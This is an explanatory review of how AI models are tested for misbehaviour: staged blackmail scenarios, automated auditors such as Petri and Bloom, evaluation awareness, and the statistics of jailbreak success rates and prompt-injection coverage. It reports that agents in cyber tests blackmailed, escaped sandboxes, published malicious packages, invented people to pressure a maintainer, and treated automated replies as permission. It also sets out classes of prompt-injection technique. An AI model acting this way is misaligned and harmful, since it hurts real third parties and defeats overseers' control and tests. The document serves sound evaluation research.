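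The control conditions only partly answer the objection. They show that pressure matters, but adding pressure also makes the story more suggestive. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. If it had just been playing along, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. This is only a correlation, though, since the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to one conclusion may also have affected what it did. The study is good evidence that these models could behave this way, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they would.

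### Automated auditors

People wrote those scenarios by hand, so covering even a handful of situations took a long time. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to automate most of this work. A person writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation to explore. A model called the auditor turns it into a scenario, plays the users, and makes up the results of the target model's tool calls. For example, if the target calls a tool to read an inbox, the auditor writes the emails. The auditor can adapt to what the target does, much as a human red-teamer would. A judge model then scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and cooperation with misuse.

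The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reported that Petri found deception and whistleblowing in its first tests, on 14 models. Some models tried to report "wrongdoing" that the scenario explicitly made harmless. The harmless scenarios serve as a control condition, and the models' behavior in them suggests that they were responding partly to the structure of the story.

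Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) describes a larger round with 181 seed instructions. Two auditors each ran every seed once, giving 362 transcripts for each target, and three judges from different developers scored them all. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, and GPT models were the least likely to take drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Grok 4 stood out for taking such steps and then misrepresenting them when questioned. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds give a model an opportunity to misbehave, which the seed writers choose more or less arbitrarily.

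Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, takes one behaviour and generates many situations that might bring it out, whereas Petri explores a given situation and looks for many kinds of bad behaviour. Bloom works in four stages, in which models analyse the description of the behaviour, invent scenarios, run them and judge the results. On 40 transcripts that people had scored, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. The developers also tested Bloom on models that were each trained to have a particular quirk, and it distinguished them from ordinary models for nine of ten quirks. This shows that Bloom can detect planted behaviour, which may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by accident.

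Anthropic says it has used Petri in the pre-release assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0, released at the same time, separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each on its own. Independent ownership should make comparisons between developers easier to trust, since Anthropic's own models are among those tested.

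### When the test environment is real

A test can't cause real damage if the auditor makes up every tool result. But cybersecurity tests usually give the agent real computers to attack, and in 2026 several of these tests reached systems outside the test environment.

The most serious incident Anthropic reviewed involved Claude Mythos 5. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a setup error like the one in the Opus 4.7 test had given the model access. Mythos 5 found a disposable email service, registered an account on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

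AISI had deliberately left internet access on in its own tests so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but he refused. Also in July, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal tests and breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

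The agents in these cases reached real systems through a mistake, a deliberate permission and an escape. A sentence in the prompt would not reliably have prevented any of these. Anthropic's prompts said there was no internet access, and the model took this as evidence that the internet it had found was fake. The network itself has to block access to real systems, so that the block works whatever the model concludes.

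Finding such incidents afterwards is also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and staff found a fourth incident only while collecting records for an outside investigator. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely in a second stage, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

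Poor isolation also spoils the measurements. One agent in AISI's test left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The 10 runs therefore aren't 10 independent failures and can't give a reliable failure rate. Opus 4.7 found accounts in the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created.

AISI is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. The last check matters because some of its agents had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible unless they went out of bounds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test, published in December, in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and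 GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, notes that AISI kept the internet off throughout. A router error still let the models pose as machines inside the network. Nobody outside was at risk, but the test measured only what an intruder could do after getting in, and AISI had meant to test the break-in too.

### Rebuilding the incidents in simulation

After a failure occurs in the real world, testers can recreate it safely and test other models on it. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI did this with a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the eventual target will install. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and ran the model in a simulation with no internet access. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts.

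According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried the attack through to the end 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 6.3% of its attempts, and GPT-5.5 never did. To win the reviewer's trust, Astra first submitted harmless contributions and posted supportive comments from other invented accounts. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

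A completed attack requires both willingness and skill. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so part of the increase may come from attacks that the older model would also have attempted if it could. AISI also reported that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often, which is better evidence of a change in willingness.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. This reply probably affected its behaviour a good deal. Astra sometimes treated it as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no. An obvious next version of the test would replace the reply with a refusal, or with no reply, and change nothing else.

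Anthropic built three scenarios from the summer's incidents. The first was a capture-the-flag task with no solution inside its stated limits. The second was a set of software and data engineering tasks that couldn't be finished without breaking out of a sandbox, the enclosed environment in which the agent works. The third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

| Share of runs with the failure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
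|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful act in capture-the-flag task | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking of models depends on the scenario. Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the eight models in the first scenario, but in the second, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of runs. In the third, Anthropic made the technical steps easy so that the test would measure only willingness to attack. None of its released models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks for reward attacked in 38% of runs, so it was possible to fail the scenario.

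These percentages don't predict how often the failure would occur in ordinary use. The auditor tries to provoke the failure, which raises the rate, and Anthropic doesn't know how often an impossible task and unclear permission occur together in practice. A scenario gives f(x) for one situation, but not that situation's share of the test distribution.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no legitimate solution. It has now added one, and it plans tests that run for thousands of turns and tests with several agents working together.

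### How does a model recognise a test?

A staged scenario can also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines the term more strictly, by its effect. Under this definition, a model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal correlated with the presence of a test, such as an unusually tidy inbox. The dependence could be strategic or an accident of training, and either could produce the same behaviour in a test.

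The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes tests is to show it transcripts and ask which are tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) did this. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for chance. Both the model and the people did better on transcripts of agents than on chats, which suggests that tests are easier to recognize in longer scenarios.

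Another method counts how often a model writes unprompted that it is being tested. *Petri 2.0* found more of this awareness in Gemini 3 Pro than in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and much more in recent Claude models than in either. The count depends on how much of a model's reasoning the tester can read. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had the full reasoning of three Claude models but not of GPT-5. The count also misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has, which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines. Test awareness has already affected published assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

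To learn whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition and observe what the model does. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model in the harmless habit of adding type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when its prompt contained signs of a test. When they adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran, it wrote code as it would in deployment, even with those signs in the prompt. The researchers had planted this habit themselves, so the method may work less well on one that arose by itself.

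In other experiments, researchers edit the scenario. When Anthropic added evidence to the Mythos 5 log that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm to real people but attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same tool results without the preceding log, were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system. Anthropic first said that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

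*Petri 2.0* tried to reduce models' awareness of being tested across many scenarios. Its designers rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back implausible ones. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned a test by a median of 47.3%, but for most models the rate of misbehaviour hardly changed. Either awareness had little effect on the behaviours measured, or the models still recognised the tests but mentioned them less often. One measure, the rate of drastic steps that nobody had requested, did fall. The designers attributed this to the more realistic scenarios burying the temptation among routine material, where some models never noticed it. A lower rate in a more realistic scenario may therefore mean only that fewer models noticed the opportunity to misbehave.

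Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more harmful than it is, the opposite of its apparent effect in the blackmail scenario. In every run of Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario with a severely harmful act, Mythos 5 had written that something about the situation was fake. It described the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs, and in the other 24% it accepted the computers as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. A test like this could overstate the harm that a model would do in a setting it recognised as real. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation, so a developer can't count on the model to recognise a real setting.

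### Why extreme scenarios are easier to spot

Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of clues that a scenario is a test. Some clues come from the environment, such as a tool that gives inconsistent answers or a user who writes like a language model. Testers can remove these with enough work. Others come from the task itself, such as unusual authority or a secret left in plain view, and testers can't remove these without removing what they are trying to test.

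A calculation with invented figures shows how strong the second kind can be. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a test, and a tempting shortcut in a coding task appears in one test in ten and one real session in a hundred. When a shortcut appears, the odds are still about 100 to 1 that the session is real. An executive who is having an affair and is about to shut the model down might also appear in one test in ten, but in only one real session in ten million. When that executive appears, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the session is a test, however convincing the emails are.

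Training can also make a model more likely to treat a scenario as a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Isolating an environment adds more clues, since a sealed network has no real websites or people. Environments also leak information that their builders overlook. AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

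### Scenarios from real work

One remedy is to build scenarios from material that models encounter in deployment. Anthropic gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool sets and codebases, then measured the realism win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the simulated transcript was judged more realistic. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% on scenarios that tempt a model to cheat at a coding task. When scenarios were sufficiently high-stakes or implausible, the task itself became the main limit on realism, as expected from the calculation above.

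Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran it in a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement portrayed Astra as far better behaved than Sol but omitted contrary independent findings, which appear only in the system card.

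AISI found Astra more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an unsanctioned attack. This is compatible with OpenAI's result. OpenAI sampled ordinary work, while AISI put both models in a situation chosen because another model had already failed in it. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a company deciding whether to give Astra its routine coding, and AISI's is more relevant to a laboratory about to run it for 20 hours on a task that may have no solution.

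Deployment data removes many of the clues in the environment and brings the cases closer to a sample from the test distribution, but testers still have to simulate. Once an agent does something the original agent didn't, there are no recorded results for its actions, so a person or program has to make up what the tools return. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its results. The tasks also come from what people asked of earlier models with earlier permissions. If the shop raises its agent's limit to £500 next month, past tickets won't show how the agent uses the higher limit.

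The rarest situations are the hardest to get this way, because even 54,000 tasks may not contain one. Some can be taken from past incidents, which AISI says provide valuable information for building tests. AISI adds that a full assessment would also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this.

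## What does an attack success rate measure?

In the spring 2025 competition on AI agents, a little over 3% of attempts succeeded. The testers also got every model to produce every target behaviour at least once, so the organisers could have truthfully reported a 100% success rate by counting target behaviours instead of attempts.

An attack success rate is normally the share of an attacker's goals that a judge counts as met, under some rule for handling repeated attempts. A goal is something the attacker wants from the model, such as a written promise of a ninety-day refund window. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found an attack success rate in 66 of them.

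Developers use the rate to argue that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers use it to argue that one attack works better than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates often can't support either claim.

### What the rate estimates

They start with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors care about these figures because they are evidence about future patients. If the 65% were measured at two years and the 40% at three, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part.

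An attack success rate is also evidence about something wider, namely the probability that an attacker meets a goal drawn from the goals of interest. That probability depends on four choices:

- the goals, and how often each would come up
- the effort allowed, including the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the model's settings
- the counting rule, which turns the results of several attempts into one verdict per goal
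- the definition of success

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival probabilities, for example, are not. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate accurately estimates its own probability. Testing more goals reduces random error, but it can't make up for failing either condition.

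Even a valid attack success rate differs from the failure rate p that an active tester estimates. The goals usually come from a list of harmful requests that someone wrote, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean 30% of ordinary conversations go wrong.

### One attempt or 392?

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) introduced an attack called generation exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, a gradient-based search that adds a string of characters to the request.

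Generation exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG refined its string over 500 steps but got only one response per goal, using the final string.

If a request succeeds with probability 0.01 on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² = 0.98

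A request that works once in a hundred tries would almost always count as a success under generation exploitation's rule and almost never under GCG's. Generation exploitation may still be the better attack, but its success rate of 0.89 against GCG's 0.31 doesn't show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would credit GCG with a success if any of 392 intermediate versions of its string had worked.

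The counting rule can change a result greatly. Suppose the attacker has five goals at the shop, and his best messages for them succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.2, 0.05, 0.01 and 0 per attempt.

| Counting rule | Expected attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All of 10 attempts succeed | 7% |
| A single attempt succeeds | 23% |
| At least one of 10 attempts succeeds | 48% |
| At least one of 392 attempts succeeds | 80% |

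The model, messages and judge are the same in every row. The "at least one" rule suits an attacker who can retry freely and recognise a success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes the "all attempts" rule to measure whether an attack works reliably, which matters to someone who wants to share it. Attackers may not always be able to retry freely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) excluded commercial models partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

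Papers sometimes use the same name for different scoring rules. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one variant of an attack worked. Others use it for the success rate of the single best variant across all goals, which can be much lower. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that a developer who looks only at the best variant may miss requests that would succeed with other variants.

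### What repetition does by itself

If many attempts raise the score of any attack, a new method should have to outperform simply repeating the original request. In 2024, Chu, Liu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per goal. For their baseline, they tried each original request once with no jailbreak, which scored 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to that model 50 times each, at a very high temperature of 2.0, and the attack success rate reached 0.83. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 and many of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the small gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. But most of the apparent advantage of the sophisticated methods could have come from the extra attempts.

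Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures don't measure how vulnerable current models are to attack. They still illustrate the counting problem, which is the same for any model whose answers vary.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. Under a judge that rated how specific and convincing each answer was, Llama 2 7B scored 0% with one response to each of 50 unaltered requests and 50% with 100 responses per request. One of the researchers read the responses and put the 50% figure at about 42% instead, in an informal check without fixed criteria. Some of the outputs were incoherent text containing words from the request, which a judge can mistake for an answer. That problem may be worse at a temperature of 2.0, so the 0.83 could be somewhat inflated.

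More attempts can also change which of two attacks has the higher success rate. Suppose attack A works half the time on 40% of the goals and never on the rest, while attack B works 10% of the time on every goal. With one attempt per goal, A succeeds on 20% of goals and B on 10%. B overtakes A at the fifth attempt, and after 50 attempts B has succeeded on 99% of goals and A on 40%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. A method that makes small random changes to the prompt did worse than a rival method when both had one attempt per goal, but better when both had 15.

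Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-attempt success rate on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 stayed near 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. The same arithmetic explains the difference. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed and raised the chance for others to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled in the average, but even a small chance per attempt greatly increases the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

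A comparison may still be unfair when both attacks get the same number of responses. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that embeds it in a story. Rewriting led by 64% to 32% when it could search from five starting points and the story attack got one response. When both could produce at most five responses, the story attack led by 66% to 16%. But rewriting also had only one starting point in the second comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer responses from that of a narrower search. Rewriting also makes extra calls that use computation but don't count toward the response limit.

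### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose two teams use the same goals, effort and counting rule. Their rates can still differ because the judge makes different mistakes on each model's answers. Let a be the true success rate for single responses. The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

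expected rate = true-positive rate × a + false-positive rate × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally safe, each with a = 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Out of 100 responses from system A, the judge correctly flags 38 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flags 8 of the 50 harmless ones, giving a rate of 0.46. For system B, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 15, giving 0.60. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but most are missed successes for A and false alarms for B.

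This can happen with real models. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reported in 2024 that their judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

If the judge's two error rates are known, the formula can be turned round:

a = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

This gives 0.5 for both systems in the example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it works poorly with a weak judge, because the denominator is then small. With a true-positive rate of 0.55 and a false-positive rate of 0.45, an error of 0.02 in the observed rate becomes an error of 0.2 in the corrected rate. Each model also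 needs its own labelled sample, because the judge's error rates can differ between models, as they did in the example above.

False positives inflate the attack success rate much more when each goal gets many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but a judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If the judge checks 392 responses per goal and its mistakes are independent, the same calculation as before gives an expected attack success rate of 98%, even though every success is a mistake by the judge.

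*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives some evidence of this. People labelled about 6,600 responses from four open-weight models. The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which draws up to 10,000 responses, fell to last place after this correction. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first, since one flag from an attack like this is weak evidence of a real success.

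Their broader claim, that judges do little better than a coin flip, calls for more caution. People labelled only responses that a first judge had flagged, so the sample left out the easy refusals and was unusually hard for the four judges being tested. The paper's label counts are also inconsistent, which makes the exact corrected rates less reliable.

### Judges with different ideas of harm

Two judges who define success differently can disagree without either making a mistake. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the rest relied on earlier work or left the decision to the judging model.

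To see how much this matters, they applied eight judges from those papers to the same 1,040 responses. Two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, had each responded to 520 harmful requests under a GCG attack. The judges were a list of refusal phrases, three trained classifiers and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. The resulting success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had labelled as successes.

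Two of the judges would have led a reader to opposite conclusions about which model was safer.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The human labels show no clear difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 labelled successes, nearly all of them fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's classifier reads the response without the request, and it flagged many of Llama 3's refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. (HarmBench's gap was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but OpenAI's was.)

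The success rate also depends on the score cutoff for counting an attack as successful. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3% from the same ratings.

Some of these differences depend on whether success means obeying the request or producing something that could do harm. A model might obey a request for fake news by writing an absurd story about pirates, which is harmless because it would fool nobody. For requests about weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues count steps towards the goal as success even if they wouldn't work, but they count fake news only if it is plausible enough to cause harm. Other researchers could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, and these labels come from a single annotator, so they are a useful reference but not definitive.

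A crude definition of success can inflate the attack success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant that the response contained no listed refusal phrase, the highest rate of the eight attacks tested. When a judge instead rated how specific and convincing each answer was, the attack succeeded 2.7% of the time, the lowest rate. The researchers had not validated this judge, so 2.7% may also be wrong. But when they read 50 of the responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, which is clearly not a successful attack.

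The choice of judge matters less when the difference between two success rates is large. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits the model's internal activity to suppress refusals. Its measured success rate was between 58 and 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on which of the eight judges was used. The choice of judge is most likely to change the conclusion when two rates are close, as they often are when developers compare successive versions of a model.

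### Are the goals harmful?

An attack success rate can be misleading even if the judge applies its definition perfectly, because the requests themselves may be harmless. Chu and colleagues' 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but some of those filed under adult content were for dating-app tips or an explanation of how adult websites sell subscriptions. A model can answer these without violating the policies under any sensible reading.

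Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering was clearly a violation for one request, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, and a model that answers "yes, tell me more" hasn't written any. The original study reported success rates above 0.80 in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a striking failure to enforce the policy, but they may instead show that the models answered permissible questions.

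Attack success rates are also hard to compare between topics, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A model may score worse on adult content than on crime only because the adult-content requests were milder. The comparison would make sense if both sets were representative samples of what real users ask.

Near-duplicate requests in a test set also distort the rate. Wan and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of 520 requests that the papers they reviewed reused more often than any other. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to others in the set by a strict measure of similarity. A weakness on one repeated request therefore counts several times, and the set provides less independent evidence than 520 distinct requests would. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests chosen to avoid such repetition.

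### When no rate is needed

Red-teaming often aims only to show that a failure exists. The shop could fix its ninety-day refund flaw without knowing what share of all possible refund promises an attacker could get.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from most of their criticism. They value it for producing examples and revealing problems that nobody had thought to measure. A team can therefore report a serious failure without giving a percentage, and a percentage from an unrepresentative set of attacks might only distract readers.

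### What a report must state

Suppose the shop's old model has an attack success rate of 40% and its new one has a rate of 25%. Before the manager can treat this as an improvement, the reports on both models must state:

- **Goals:** what the requests were, who chose them, and whether complying with each would really be a failure.
- **System:** the model version, its hidden instructions, temperature and other settings, and any safeguards around it.
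- **Effort:** the attacker's access and tools, the number of attempts and separate searches per goal, and when the attacker stopped.
- **Counting rule:** whether the rate is a share of attempts or goals, and whether a goal needs one success or several.
- **Definition of success:** whether obeying the request is enough or the response must also be able to cause harm.
- **Judge:** its version, instructions and cutoff, and its error rates against human labels for each model and attack.
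- **Baseline:** how the original requests score with the same number of attempts and no attack.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of distinct goals and how much the rate varies when the team repeats the whole test.

With 50 independent goals per model, the 15-percentage-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance alone could plausibly explain it. If the reports used different counting rules, the manager can't correct for that from the two percentages, but someone could recount the results if both teams had saved every response and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the saved data from earlier studies wasn't detailed enough.

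## How much of the space of possible failures does a red-team exercise cover?

Two red teams can report the same attack success rate after very different searches. Suppose each meets 20 of its 50 goals, one by repeating a single trick and the other by using fifteen. Both report 40%, but the team that used fifteen tricks knows much more about where the model is weak. Their searches differ in coverage, which is how much of the range of possible failures a set of test cases can reveal.

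Nobody can list every possible failure. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, put the number of possible texts just 50 tokens long at around 10²⁵⁰. A published coverage figure is therefore a share of a list that people drew up, or a comparison with a set of examples.

### Four things called coverage

| Coverage of | What the shop's red team tried | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | Invented refund terms | Leaked customer addresses |
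| Kinds of technique | Claims of an earlier promise | Messages dressed up as notes from the manager |
| Languages and settings | English, in the chat window | Polish, or an email that the agent reads |
| Inputs users really send | Fifty carefully written attacks | The hurried, misspelt questions in real traffic |

A red team can cover one dimension of the space of possible failures well and the others badly. If it tests every kind of harm but uses only one technique and only English, it can still truthfully report that it covered all the harms.

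Testers can easily neglect language. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, note that most testing is confined to English, and point to a Chinese test set that exposed weaknesses English-centred sets had missed. Their review is broad and doesn't measure how much English-only testing misses. The shop could find out by pursuing the same goals in each language its customers use.

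### Filling in a list

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of categories in which the team found at least one failure. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* for six kinds of harm, including data theft and misuse of tools. Their program found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and they report full category coverage. Six findings, one in each category, would have produced the same result, so full coverage doesn't show whether the team searched any category thoroughly.

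Damianakis and Psounis classify techniques instead of harms. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers prompt injection, in which planted text overrides an agent's instructions. It sorts attacks into six classes by how the attacker builds the text: reworking the instruction itself, faking its source, disguising the wording, supplying a reason to comply, inventing a scenario, or dictating the form of the answer. One attack can combine several of these.

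They labelled 4,663 attack templates from fixed public test sets and 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences.

| Class | Share of templates in fixed test sets | Share of templates in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Faked source | 35% | 76% |
| Disguised wording | 5% | 69% |
| Reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Invented scenario | 14% | 4% |

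The people attacking a live defence relied heavily on methods that are mostly missing from the fixed sets. Four benchmarks commonly used to test agent defences each contain only two to four of the six classes, so a defence can score well on one of them without being tested against the remaining classes. This evidence comes from a single competition in which most entries failed, so it shows what attackers tried, which may differ from what works.

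### A program built for coverage

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) turned the taxonomy into an attack program. It divides the six classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, the program first tries a standard attack. A language model then writes one short attack for every sub-technique, and rewrites each failed attack up to three times after a judge model diagnoses why it failed. This allows up to 529 attempts per scenario, but the program stops at its first success.

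They ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. They compared it with three existing programs. PIMiner builds up a library of strategies, Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo has a language model improve its attacks through trial and error. Another language model then labelled the techniques in each program's first successful attack on each scenario, without being shown which program had written it.

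| Program | Techniques that worked, out of 34 | Average number in 98 successes | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 22.9 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the standard attack only | 20 | 14.9 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | Ran on three of the four groups of jobs |

Climbing the Hill broke the model in about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. It is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know how easily the model breaks, while the sweep is better for collecting varied examples to train the next model.

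AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5 when each program contributes the same number of successes. Many of AutoPI's extra techniques must therefore be rare among its successes, although each counts as much on the list as a technique that worked hundreds of times.

The existing programs together missed six techniques, all of which worked for AutoPI. AutoPI missed three, each of which worked for another program. All 34 techniques could therefore break this model, so a technique's absence from one program's results did not mean that the model could resist it.

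A single success also does not mean that the team has explored a technique fully. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one way of faking the source. The general attacker had evidently not exploited that method fully.

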